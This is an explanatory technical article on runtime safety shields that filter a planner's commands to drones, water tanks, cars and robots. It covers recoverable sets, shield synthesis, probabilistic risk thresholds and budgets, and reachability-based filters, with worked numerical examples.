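# Runtime safety shields for planner-controlled systems and the mismatch between planned and actual state

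## What is a runtime safety shield, and which versions of the state does it deal with?

A runtime safety shield is a component that checks each command sent to a running machine and replaces those that could lead to harm. The commands come from a planner, which can be a search algorithm, an optimiser, a learned policy, a language model or a person. They act on the plant, which is the physical system together with its surroundings. The shield passes a command unchanged if it leaves the plant able to stay safe. Otherwise, the shield executes something else, and each such replacement is called an override.

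Engineers also call a runtime safety shield a "safety filter" or "runtime assurance". The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses "safety filter" for a shield that adjusts a command slightly, and "runtime assurance" for one that hands control to a backup controller, a simple and trusted program that can keep the plant safe. Usage is looser in practice. For example, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) applies "run time assurance" to both.

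Shields are attractive because nobody has to prove the planner safe. Engineers cannot work through every behaviour of a large neural network in advance, but they can verify a small checker. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the checker gets no harder as the planner grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when the planner changes.

### One control cycle

A small laboratory set-up contains all the parts. De Niza, Andersson and Moreno, in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, describe a toy drone that has to stay inside a geofence, a virtual boundary around the permitted area. A person steered it with a game controller. The person stood in for a learned planner, since nobody can model either one's commands beforehand. One cycle goes like this:

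1. Sensors take measurements. Six motion-capture cameras film reflective dots on top of the drone.
2. An estimator turns the measurements into a state. A desktop computer calculates the drone's position from the video and sends it to a laptop.
3. The planner proposes a command, say "fly east".
4. The shield, on the laptop, works out where that command could take the drone before the next cycle. If the drone would still be inside the fence with room to stop, the command goes through. If not, the shield sends "hover".
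5. The actuators, here the propellers, carry out whatever command reaches them.
6. The plant moves, and the sensors measure again.

In the worked model by de Niza and colleagues, the shield leaves the drone room to stop by intervening once it is within $\delta_P + \delta_B$ of a fence, where $\delta_P$ is the farthest the drone can fly in one cycle and $\delta_B$ is the farthest it can drift against the correction. The override in this model steers the drone back into the area, though hovering is a simpler choice. With made-up values of 20 centimetres for $\delta_P$ and 50 centimetres for $\delta_B$, overrides begin 70 centimetres from the fence.

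The shield can also finish its check too late. De Niza and colleagues ran their check on a general-purpose logic solver and had no guaranteed upper limit on its running time, so they added a second piece of verified code that sends "hover" just before the deadline if no other command has arrived. In the experiments, the solver overran and this code kept the drone inside the fence.

Current systems put the shield in the same place. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone for agile flight with a shield between the learned policy and the flight controller. The shield runs 100 times a second and has no learned parameters. The designers added it in a second version, after tests showed the limits of a learned safety layer.

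### Alarms and training penalties

Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor radioed three times from another aircraft for the student to recover. These warnings could not help because only a conscious pilot could act on them. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

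The cockpit warning was only a monitor, while the collision-avoidance system was a shield because it had authority over the human planner's command. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that a robot's alarm prevents nothing unless some component has the authority to intervene, a safe alternative to execute, and enough time to execute it.

A shield acts on every command, during training and afterwards, whereas a training penalty only discourages unsafe actions. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and a penalty subtracts reward for dangerous ones. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that the agent still has to try actions in order to learn, and that the finished policy may still pick an unsafe one. A stricter variant gives harm its own cost and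 caps the expected total per episode, but as Gao and colleagues stress, this cap holds on average, so some individual runs can still end badly. The shield also has to stay on after training. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, considered punishing the agent for each unsafe proposal that the shield corrects, and found no guarantee that the final policy would be free of such proposals.

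### Origins

Several fields arrived at the idea separately. Ramadge and Wonham, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), modelled a plant as a generator of event sequences and looked for a supervisor that keeps the sequences legal while ruling out as few as possible. Their supervisor can disable certain events but cannot force any. The Simplex architecture was developed in the 1990s because factories kept outdated software for fear that a faulty upgrade would stop production. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, let engineers install a new controller in a running plant, with a trusted "safety unit" able to take over. In their demonstration, audience members could rewrite the code that balanced an inverted pendulum, and even buggy code did not degrade the control. Seto, Krogh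 and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the design to a chip-making process. The word "shield" dates from *Shield Synthesis* (2015), in which Roderick Bloem and colleagues dealt with digital circuits such as a traffic-light controller that must never give two crossing roads a green light. Some earlier enforcement methods halted an offending program or delayed its actions until they had proved safe, but a circuit that must produce an output at every step can do neither. Their shield corrects the output immediately and changes it as little as possible. Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning in 2017, and Fulton and Platzer independently published a closely related method in 2018.

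Besides safety, the 2015 and 2017 papers both require minimal interference, which means a shield should block a command only when passing it could make a violation unavoidable. Without this requirement, a shield could meet its specification by keeping the drone on the ground.

### Safe now and still recoverable

A shield has to detect unavoidable danger because one that checks only for present danger can act too late. Call the states that currently break no safety rule the safe set. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second, brakes at 5 metres per second squared at most, and takes a new command every tenth of a second. It needs $v^2/2a = 40$ metres to stop. At 30 metres from the edge, the car is still in the safe set, but it will go over the cliff whatever command it receives.

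A shield therefore needs a smaller set, the recoverable set, which contains the safe states from which some sequence of commands keeps the plant safe from then on. Write $R(a,s)$ for all the states that command $a$ can lead to from state $s$ within one cycle. The recoverable set $C$ is the largest part of the safe set with the property that

$$\text{for every } s \in C \text{ there is a command } a \text{ with } R(a,s) \subseteq C.$$

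The shield passes a proposed command $a$ if $R(a,s) \subseteq C$ and otherwise replaces it with one that meets this condition. For the car, $C$ is the set of states whose distance to the edge is at least the braking distance $v^2/2a$, where $a$ is the deceleration rather than the command. Suppose the car is 41 metres from the edge, travelling at 20 metres per second, and the planner proposes to hold speed. The car can still stop in time, but a tenth of a second later it would be 39 metres away and could not. The shield therefore brakes now, and the car stops one metre short of the edge.

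*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the literature uses "safe states" inconsistently. Hobbs and colleagues call the states that break no rule the "constraint set" and reserve "safe set" for states that a controller can keep safe for all time. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set but outside the safe set. De Niza and colleagues use the term "enforceable" states. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) gives three more names for the recoverable set: the maximal controlled invariant set in control theory, the viability kernel in viability theory and the winning region in games.

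### The Markov decision process

Much of the work on shields, and nearly all of reinforcement learning, describes the plant as a Markov decision process (MDP). Alshiekh and colleagues write it as a tuple

$$\mathcal{M} = (S, s_I, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{R}).$$

$S$ is the set of states, $s_I$ the initial state and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. The function $\mathcal{P}$ gives the probability of each possible next state for the current state and chosen action. $\mathcal{R}$ assigns a numerical reward to each transition. "Markov" means the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent looks for a policy (a rule that picks an action in each state) that maximizes the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

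Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone over a grid of cells, some of which contain buildings. The states are cells and the actions are the four compass directions. The wind blows from the south-west, so in one cell the action "north" takes the drone one cell north with probability $p$ and into a building to the north-east with probability $1-p$. A shield does not use $\mathcal{R}$, since it needs only the safety rules and the possible transitions. It can treat the wind as an opponent and exclude any cell from which the wind could force a crash, or it can use the probabilities and accept a small risk.

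### Planned, estimated and actual state

A basic MDP has one state $s$, which both the agent and the shield observe exactly. Könighofer and colleagues concede that this may be unrealistic. A real machine has at least three versions of the state, and the shield adds a model of how the plant moves.

| | What it is | Where it resides | In the geofence laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned state | The state that the planner assumes now or predicts for later | Planner | Where the person steering takes the drone to be, and where they expect it to go |
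| Estimated state | The state computed from sensor readings | Estimator, which supplies the shield and often the planner too | The position that the desktop computer sends out |
| Actual state | The true physical state | The plant; no component sees it directly | Where the drone really is |
| Model of motion | The states that a command can lead to within one cycle | Shield | The distances $\delta_P$ and $\delta_B$ |

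A state mismatch is a difference between any two of the planned, estimated and actual states. A model mismatch is a difference between the plant's modeled response to commands and its actual response.

Errors in the estimated state are more dangerous than errors in the planned state. If only the planned state is wrong, the planner will propose bad commands and the shield will replace them, as it is designed to. But the shield uses the estimated state in its own check, so an error there can let an unsafe command through. If the car in the earlier example is 41 metres from the cliff but the estimate is 45, the shield calculates that holding speed for a tenth of a second will leave 43 metres, which is enough to stop, and allows the command. The car is then actually 39 metres from the cliff, and even full braking will take it a metre past the edge.

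*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) explicitly separates three versions of the state: the planned state, which is the planner's record of the situation; the estimated state, which only physical measurements can update; and the true state. It proves that the robot never starts an irreversible action unless that action's preconditions actually hold, whatever planner is used and however mistaken its record is. For example, the planner can't trigger the next irreversible step by falsely reporting that a job is finished. However, the proof assumes that sensing writes true values into the estimated state, so the guarantee doesn't cover errors in that state.

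Whether that is reasonable depends on the sensors. The *Aero-VPA* shield gets the drone's position, velocity and attitude from odometry, which tracks the drone's own motion, and uses the same estimate to place obstacles in a 15-second memory. It has no map to check the estimate against. The problem is worse when the shield shares inputs with the planner. *Towards Safe World Models* points out that a filter fed by the same corrupted camera stream or map as the planner can repeat the planner's error, in which case the second check adds little.

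### What the guarantee depends on

The safety proof for most shields is a short induction. The plant starts in the recoverable set. In every recoverable state, at least one command keeps the plant in that set, and the shield lets only such commands through, so the plant never leaves. Each step relies on $s$ being the actual state, on $R(a,s)$ containing everything the plant might do, and on the command taking effect within the cycle. Every shield's safety guarantee is therefore conditional on the state, the model and the timing being as assumed. Shields with probabilistic guarantees bound the risk instead, under the same kind of conditions.

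The car example shows how little slack a shield may have. At 41 metres, with a correct estimate, the shield brakes and the car stops in time. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver 4 metres per second squared instead of 5, the car needs 50 metres to stop and overshoots the edge by nine. If the brakes deliver the full 5 but the command takes effect one cycle late, the car rolls two metres first and overshoots by one. A designer can add slack by making the shield brake earlier, but the shield will then override the planner more often.

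Könighofer and colleagues write that a shield's guarantees are always relative to the model of the world, and that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Hobbs and colleagues write that guarantees derived from a model are invalid once the real system deviates from it significantly. De Niza and colleagues require the worst-case delay between sensing a drone's position and correcting its movement to be shorter than the time available to stop it at a fence. Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield by solving a game against the environment. If the environment ever does something that the model excludes, the shield counts as having won, whatever happens to the plant afterwards.

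## How does a shield work out which discrete actions are safe?

For the car at the cliff, the braking-distance formula gives the recoverable set. Few plants are that simple, but when a plant has finitely many states and actions, a computer can find the set by elimination. It starts with every state that breaks no rule and removes those from which no choice of actions is sure to prevent a violation.

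Alshiekh and colleagues explain the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open, and none while it is closed. Users draw off between 0 and 1 litre per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. The planner is a learning agent whose goal is to save heating energy. It is not given a model of how energy use depends on the water level, and the shield doesn't need one because the rules and the flow limits are enough to work out which actions are safe.

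### From a rule to a game

The engineer first writes the rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. $G$ stands for "at every step" and $X$ for "at the next step". So $G(\text{level} < 100)$ forbids overflow, and

$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close}\big)$$

requires a valve that closes to stay closed for the two steps after that. Standard algorithms translate such formulas into a safety automaton, a finite machine that reads each observation and action and enters an error state when a rule is broken. The automaton remembers only what the rules need. For the tank, that is the valve's setting and how much longer the valve has to keep it.

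A second automaton models the plant. It lists which changes of water level are possible under each valve setting, and leaves out the heater and all probabilities. The model can be coarse but must be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real tank can do and may also include things the tank never does.

The two automata run side by side, and each pair of their states is a position in a game between the system and its environment. At each turn, the environment picks any behaviour the model allows, and the system picks an action. The system wins if play never reaches the rule automaton's error state, so a winning strategy must avoid that state whatever the environment picks.

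Solving the game is a matter of repeated deletion. Let $W_0$ be the safe set, and let $R(a,s)$ again be all the states that action $a$ can lead to from state $s$. Each round keeps only the states with a way to remain among the survivors:

$$W_{i+1} = \{\, s \in W_i : \text{some action } a \text{ has } R(a,s) \subseteq W_i \,\}.$$

After $k$ rounds, the remaining states are those from which the system can stay safe for at least $k$ more steps. Because there are finitely many states, a round eventually deletes nothing. The set $W$ left at that fixed point is the winning region, or recoverable set. The finished shield permits $a$ in $s$ if $R(a,s) \subseteq W$. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) gives the loop and this rule as pseudocode.

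### The water tank worked through

We count the water in whole litres and describe a state by the level, the valve setting and the number $r$ of further seconds the valve must keep that setting ($r$ is 2, 1 or 0). There are 99 permissible levels, two settings and three values of $r$, so the loop starts with 594 states.

- Round 1 deletes the states in which the valve must stay open ($r \geq 1$) at 98 or 99 litres, because one more second can add 2 litres. It also deletes those in which the valve must stay closed at 1 litre, because one more second can empty the tank.
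- Round 2 deletes the states with an open valve, $r = 2$ and 96 or 97 litres, since these can lead to 98 or 99 litres with a second still to go. On the low side, it deletes the state with a closed valve, $r = 2$ and 2 litres.
- Round 3 deletes nothing.

Only nine states are removed, but they determine what the shield permits. If the valve opens at level $\ell$, then a second later the level may be $\ell + 2$ with $r = 2$. That state is in $W$ only if its level is at most 95 litres, so the shield permits opening only up to 93. A direct calculation gives the same limit. The valve can close after three seconds, which stops the level rising. In that time, the full inflow of 2 litres per second with no outflow adds 6 litres, which takes 93 to 99 but 94 to 100.

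The lower limit works the same way. A valve that closes must stay closed for three seconds, during which users may draw 3 litres. That would empty a tank holding 3 litres but leave 1 litre in a tank holding 4, so the shield permits closing the valve only at 4 litres or more. After three seconds the valve can reopen, and the inflow of at least 1 litre per second then covers the outflow of at most 1 litre per second. If the level drops to 1 litre while the valve is closed and free to move, the shield opens it and keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres again.

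Alshiekh and colleagues derived the same limits from a game with 602 states, most of them winning. Building the shield took less than a second on their computer.

### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A shield can use the winning region either before or after the planner chooses an action. A list-giving shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues call "preemptive", gives the planner a list of permitted actions to choose from. A correcting shield, which they call "post-posed", checks the planner's choice and replaces it if it isn't permitted. With the tank at 95 litres and the valve closed, a list-giving shield offers only "close". If the planner proposes "open" in the same state, a correcting shield sends "close" instead.

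A shield that gives the planner a list of permitted actions only works if the planner can restrict its choice to that list. A correcting shield works with any planner, including one finished years ago, but it has to decide which permitted action to substitute. The basic construction uses an arbitrary fixed one. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the planner submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield executes the highest-ranked permitted one. For steering-type commands, Corsi and colleagues use the permitted command numerically closest to the proposed one, but they note that this is only a heuristic and that choosing the best substitute is an open problem.

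Papers use the terms "pre-shield" and "post-shield" differently. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) uses "pre-shield" for a shield that lists the safe actions and "post-shield" for one that corrects the chosen action. Corsi and colleagues use "pre-shielding" for a shield that is active during training and "post-shielding" for one added afterwards.

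### Proofs of correctness and minimal interference

The shield is correct if it always has an action to permit and the plant never breaks a rule while it behaves as modeled. The first condition holds because the loop has deleted every state without such an action. The second follows from the induction given earlier and because the rule automaton reads the observations and actions that actually occur, so the real sequence obeys the rule if the pair of automata stays in $W$.

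To prove minimal interference, Alshiekh and colleagues suppose that the shield blocks an action $a$ after some history. They then construct a different plant that fits both the history and the model, and in which every behaviour that the model allows has positive probability. Since the shield blocked $a$, the environment can force a violation after $a$ using only allowed behaviours. A violation of a safety rule always occurs within finitely many steps, and each step has positive probability in this plant, so the violation does too. Taking $a$ therefore creates a risk that no later choice can remove. The history does not distinguish this plant from the actual one, so the shield had to block $a$.

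What counts as "minimal" therefore depends on the model. If the real tank's inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres per second, opening at 94 litres is harmless, since the level can reach 98.5 at most. The shield still blocks it, because its model allows an inflow of 2. Corsi and colleagues face the same problem when they divide a robot's continuous state space into grid cells and treat each cell as one state. Their shields are sound but can reject safe commands. A finer grid reduces needless overrides but takes more computation.

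### When the plant leaves the model

If a pipe bursts and the tank loses 5 litres in a second, the model has no transition for that change. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the game then moves to a "paradise state", from which the system always wins.

Behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the shield because the shield only has to work in environments that conform to the model. If such behaviour counted as a loss, the environment could win any game by departing from the model, so no state would be winning and no shield would exist. However, every action from the paradise state leads to a win, so once the plant departs from the model, the safety guarantee lapses and the finished shield permits every action from then on. It would let the planner close the valve at 2 litres with the pipe still leaking.

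The construction does at least reveal some of these moments, because reaching the paradise state proves that the model is wrong. An engineer can use that event to trigger an alarm or a backup controller, though Alshiekh and colleagues don't do so.

### Permitting a small risk

The shields described so far block any action that could lead to a violation, however improbable. In a windy or crowded environment, this can rule out nearly every action. In one small test by Heck and colleagues, set in a corridor with slippery cells and a pit, such a shield allowed 2% of a reward-seeking agent's actions. If every state carries some risk, the winning region is empty and no such shield exists.

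Probabilistic shields use the probabilities of an MDP instead. Write $V(s)$ for the smallest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s$. The risk of an action is then

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathcal{P}(s,a,s')\, V(s'),$$

the chance of disaster if the planner takes $a$ now and the safest actions from then on. In practice designers often count only disasters within a fixed number of steps, the look-ahead.

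A relative threshold compares $\sigma(s,a)$ with the risk of the safest available action. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) permits $a$ if $\delta \cdot \sigma(s,a)$ is no larger than that risk, so $\delta = 0.5$ allows actions with up to twice the smallest risk. An absolute threshold permits $a$ if $\sigma(s,a) \leq \lambda$ for a fixed $\lambda$.

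In an example with probabilities taken from Heck and colleagues, a delivery robot has three stretches to cover. On each of the first two, it can take a shortcut with a 10% chance of crashing or a detour with none. The last stretch carries a 10% chance of crashing whatever the robot does. The operator will accept a total risk of 20%. At the start, the shortcut has a risk of $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 19\%$ and the detour 10%, so a relative threshold with $\delta = 0.5$ permits the shortcut. The risks are the same on the second stretch, so the shield permits that shortcut too. A robot that takes both shortcuts crashes with probability $1 - 0.9^3 = 27.1\%$, which exceeds the operator's limit.

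An absolute threshold of 20% also permits both shortcuts, so it doesn't keep the total below 20% either. Unlike a relative threshold, though, it does imply some limit on the total. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that a relative threshold always permits the safest action in a state, even when that action is disastrous.

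Scarbro and colleagues prove that under an absolute threshold, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within $n$ steps is at most

$$1 - (1-\lambda)^n,$$

provided that the shield permits at least one action at the start and in every safe state the plant can reach. The argument is that each permitted action leads straight to an unsafe state with probability at most $\lambda$, so at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the runs that were safe before a step are safe after it.

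The bound grows quickly. With $\lambda = 0.01$ it is 9.6% over 10 steps, 63% over 100 and more than 99% over 500. To keep it at 1% over 100 steps, $\lambda$ has to be about one in ten thousand. Some plants reach the bound, such as a machine that can either idle safely or take a risky action with a 1% chance of failure. The shield calculates the risk of taking the risky action once and then idling forever, finds that it is 1%, and permits the action. At the next step it repeats the calculation and permits the action again. A longer look-ahead doesn't help, because $\sigma$ is always calculated as if the planner will choose the safest action from the next step on.

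### Stuck states

The proviso about permitted actions is restrictive because, under an absolute threshold, the plant can reach a stuck state, in which every action has a risk above $\lambda$. This can happen by chance. Suppose an action has a 2% chance of leading to a state where even the best option has a 50% chance of disaster. The action's risk is 1%, so a shield with $\lambda = 0.01$ permits it, and one time in fifty the plant ends up stuck. A short look-ahead can also lead to a stuck state. If a one-way corridor ends in a pit, a shield that looks ten steps ahead will let the robot enter when the pit is eleven steps away. One step later, every action leads to certain disaster within the look-ahead. Scarbro and colleagues construct plants in which a permitted action leads to a stuck state with a probability arbitrarily close to 1.

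They suggest treating a stuck state as a signal to stop or to give control to a person, which works for an aircraft on a taxiway but less well for one in the air. Könighofer and colleagues instead fall back on the safest available action. This keeps the plant running, but total risk is no longer limited, because even the safest available action may be very risky.

### Carrying a risk budget

A per-step threshold has no memory of risks already taken. The robot that gambled on the first shortcut gets the same allowance on the second as one that took the detour. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fix this by adding a number $q$ to the state, the probability of disaster still allowed from here on. It starts at the total $p$ that the operator accepts. With each action $a$, the planner also declares what $q$ will be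 in each possible next state, subject to

$$\sum_{s'} \mathcal{P}(s,a,s')\, q(s') \leq q(s) \quad\text{and}\quad q(s') \geq \beta(s'),$$

where $\beta$ is a close upper estimate of the minimum risk $V$. The first condition stops the planner from handing out more risk than it has. The second stops it from promising a level of safety that no behaviour can deliver.

The total risk then stays within $p$. At an unsafe state, $\beta$ is 1, so $q$ must also be 1. Because $q$ starts at $p$ and never rises on average, it can reach 1 with probability at most $p$.

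The delivery robot starts with $q = 0.2$. If it takes the first shortcut, the crash outcome uses up 0.1, which leaves $(0.2 - 0.1)/0.9 \approx 0.111$ if it survives. The shield then blocks the second shortcut, which needs 0.19, and allows the detour, which needs 0.1. The total risk of this route is 19%. If the robot takes the detour first, it keeps the full 0.2, so the shield allows the second shortcut.

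If the values of $V$ are exact, the best policy under the shield is also the best of all policies that respect the limit $p$, so the budget, unlike a cautious per-step threshold, doesn't reduce the achievable reward. Any error in the estimate of $V$ must be an overestimate. Ordinary value iteration, which computes $V$ by updating every state from its neighbours until the values settle, approaches the true risk from below and would make the plant look safer than it is. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use a variant that also maintains an upper bound. Their largest test, a version of Pac-Man, has more than 100,000 states, not counting the positions of the coins, which don't affect safety.

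All this requires known probabilities. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) extends the budget to cases where the probabilities are unknown, but the guarantee then depends on how accurately the agent has estimated the risks.

### Why probabilistic shields have to choose

When the risk tolerance is zero, a shield can be safe and never interfere with a safe planner. Heck and colleagues prove that for any tolerance strictly between 0 and 1, there are plants for which no shield can do both.

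In their counterexample, a fair coin sends the agent to room 1 or room 2. Each room has a harmless action and a fatal one, and the operator tolerates a 50% risk of death. An agent that would choose the fatal action only in room 1 has a total risk of 50%, which is within the tolerance, so a shield that never interferes with safe planners must permit the fatal action there. By the same reasoning, it must permit the fatal action in room 2, but then an agent that chooses the fatal action in both rooms is certain to die. The problem arises because the tolerance applies to the risk across both possible outcomes of the toss, while the shield observes only the outcome that occurred. The budget of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoids this by requiring the planner to declare before the toss how it divides the 50% between the rooms.

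For planners that make no such declarations, Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. Their optimistic shield adds up how much riskier the planner's choices have been than the safest ones, and starts blocking actions when the total would exceed the tolerance. It never changes a safe planner's choices, but in the coin example it permits the fatal action in both rooms. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst case for every branch it hasn't observed. This guarantees safety, but in their tests the shield was as restrictive as one with zero tolerance.

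A shield built up from examples is more useful in practice. It begins by permitting only the safest actions, then goes through a log of situations and choices. For each entry, it calculates the risk of the most dangerous behaviour that the enlarged shield would permit, and adds the entry only if that risk is within the tolerance. The order of the log matters. In the coin example, the shield permits the fatal action only in whichever room comes first in the log. Another version learns from each episode instead of a log. It must wait until the episode ends before adding anything, because a shield that updates during a run could permit the fatal action in room 1 when the coin lands one way and in room 2 when it lands the other.

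One of the test plants is a delivery drone that might hit other drones. These are the results for a planner that ignores safety, with a tolerance of 20%:

| Shield | Probability of a crash | Share of actions permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 100% |
| Zero tolerance | 0% | 21% |
| Relative threshold (fixed margin above the safest action) | 24% | 100% |
| Built from a log | 20% | 66% |
| Built between episodes | 16% | 54% |
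| Built from a log, ignoring history | 5% | 24% |

The relative threshold had no effect here, while the shield built from a log reached the tolerance without exceeding it. The last row shows the value of memory. A shield without memory must give the same answer in a state however the drone got there, so it has to refuse many actions that would be acceptable after a careful start. In a power-management test, however, the version without memory sometimes permitted more than the others.

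### Computing time, and shields that change

Each round of the elimination loop takes time roughly proportional to the number of transitions in the model, which is manageable, but the number of states multiplies with every new variable. A robot on a grid of 100 cells has 100 possible positions, but with three other robots on the same grid there are 100 million combinations. Coarse models reduce this number. In the experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, every shield with a reported synthesis time took at most about two seconds to synthesize. The shield for their self-driving car, for example, only registered which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall.

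Könighofer and colleagues avoid the full computation by working out the shield during operation. A robot in a corridor has no decision to make until the next junction, so the shield can use that time to analyse the actions available there, considering only the states that the robot and its neighbours could reach soon. They tested this on a two-player version of the game *Snake*, where looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second even in the worst case. They cite an earlier shield, precomputed for a map of similar size, that took about six hours to look 10 steps ahead, although that setting had four opponents. Longer snakes greatly enlarge the full state space but made little difference to the online computation.

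The heavy computation moves to the look-ahead, where computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps. At close to 30 steps, the worst cases took minutes. Könighofer and colleagues give no upper limit on how long an analysis can take, so the robot may reach the junction before the shield has finished. They recommend the method only where the robot can safely wait.

Rules can also change during operation. A robot exploring an unmapped building discovers obstacles one at a time, and each discovery changes the safe set. Preparing a shield for every combination of $m$ possible obstacles would take $2^m$ computations, and recomputing the shield at each discovery is slow. Corsi and colleagues compute one shield per obstacle in advance. When several obstacles are in view, they intersect the corresponding shields, allowing only actions that all of them permit.

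Intersecting the shields can leave some states with no permitted action, for example where the shield for one obstacle permits only "left" and the shield for another permits only "right". Such a state has to be removed, along with any action that might lead to it, which may leave further states with no permitted action. Running the elimination loop on what remains removes these too. Corsi and colleagues prove that the result is the same shield that a full computation for the combined rule would have produced. The loop is also faster than usual, because the separate shields have already excluded most of the dangerous transitions. In their experiments, the preparation took minutes and each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, up to five times faster than starting afresh. That may be fast enough for a slow indoor robot, but it may be too slow for a car on a motorway,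 which covers a hundred metres in three or four seconds.

When the shield is updated while the robot is moving, an obstacle could also come into view when the robot is already too close to stop, leaving no action that the new shield permits. Corsi and colleagues prevent this by treating everything outside the robot's field of view as an obstacle. The robot then always moves slowly enough to stop within the area it can see, and each new observation can only enlarge the set of safe states.

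## How does a shield filter commands to a vehicle or robot in continuous motion?

A car's speed and braking can take any value within a range, so a shield cannot list the car's states and actions as it does for the water tank. Engineers can reduce the numbers to yes-or-no statements and build a discrete shield on those, but *Shield Synthesis for Real*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues, shows that such a shield can require impossible values. In the paper's engine controller, the relative error of the air-fuel mixture must stay below 0.2 in one mode and below 0.02 after a change to another. A shield that treats the two limits as unrelated can require an error that is above 0.2 and below 0.02 at once. Even when a solution exists, a general-purpose solver may pick any number in the permitted range, so the corrected signal can jump about. Wu and colleagues exclude the impossible combinations when they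 build the shield and favour smooth corrections.

Engineers can also work directly with the equations of motion, and the car from the cliff example, now approaching a stationary obstacle, is enough to compare four ways of doing so. It again travels at $v = 20$ metres per second and brakes at $b = 5$ metres per second squared at most. Its distance to the obstacle is $d$, its planner wants to hold speed, and the command $u$ is the acceleration. Define

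$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

the distance that would be left over if the car braked fully from now on. The recoverable set is $h \geq 0$. At a gap of 50 metres, the car needs 40 to stop, so $h = 10$. Assume for now that the readings are exact and the brakes work as specified.

### Switching to a backup controller

The Simplex filter predicts the state at the end of the next cycle and switches to a backup controller if that state is not recoverable. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives this as a one-line rule, which in the notation used here is

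$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{plan}} & \text{if } \phi(x, u_{\text{plan}}) \in C \\ u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the current state, $\phi$ the predicted next state and $C$ the recoverable set. With a cycle of a tenth of a second, holding speed uses up 2 metres per cycle. The filter passes the planner's command five times, while the gap shrinks from 50 metres to 40, and then brakes fully.

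Often nobody can write down $C$. For such cases, Hobbs and colleagues describe an implicit version. It needs only a backup controller and a small region where that controller is known to be safe, such as standstill. In each cycle, the filter simulates the backup controller from the predicted state. It passes the planner's command if the simulated car breaks no rule and ends in the safe region.

The filter is then only as permissive as its backup controller. If the backup brakes at 4 metres per second squared when the car could manage 5, it needs 50 metres to stop instead of 40, so the filter takes over 10 metres earlier.

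### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest possible recoverable set from the equations of motion. It starts with a function $\ell(x)$ that measures how far a state is from breaking a rule and is negative once a rule is broken. For the car, $\ell$ is the distance $d$. The value function is

$$V(x) = \sup_{u(\cdot)} \, \min_{\tau \geq 0} \, \ell(x(\tau)),$$

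the smallest margin that will ever occur if the controller does as well as possible from now on. The recoverable set is where $V \geq 0$, and its boundary is where $V = 0$. The car's best option is full braking, and the gap is smallest when it comes to rest, so $V = d - v^2/2b$. For this car, then, $V$ is the same function as $h$.

Most machines have no such formula, so a computer has to find $V$ numerically. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, give the discrete-time version as

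$$V(x) = \min\big\{\ell(x),\ \max_{u} V(f(x,u))\big\},$$

where $f(x,u)$ is the next state. This resembles the elimination loop for discrete shields, with a number for each state in place of a yes or no. A state's value can exceed neither its present margin nor the best value within reach. In continuous time, the same reasoning leads to a partial differential equation.

The method also handles opponents and disturbances. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, take the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. One is the controller, and the other plays a disturbance $w$ that always makes the worst choice and can react instantly to the controller's. The solution then yields the safest command as well:

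$$u^*(x) = \arg\max_{u} \min_{w} \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x,u,w),$$

where $f$ is now the rate of change of the state. For the car without disturbances, the expression to maximize is $-v(1 + u/b)$. It is largest at $u = -b$, where it equals zero, so full braking preserves the leftover distance exactly. The basic filter passes the planner's command while $V > 0$ and otherwise sends $u^*$. On the car, it behaves like the Simplex filter.

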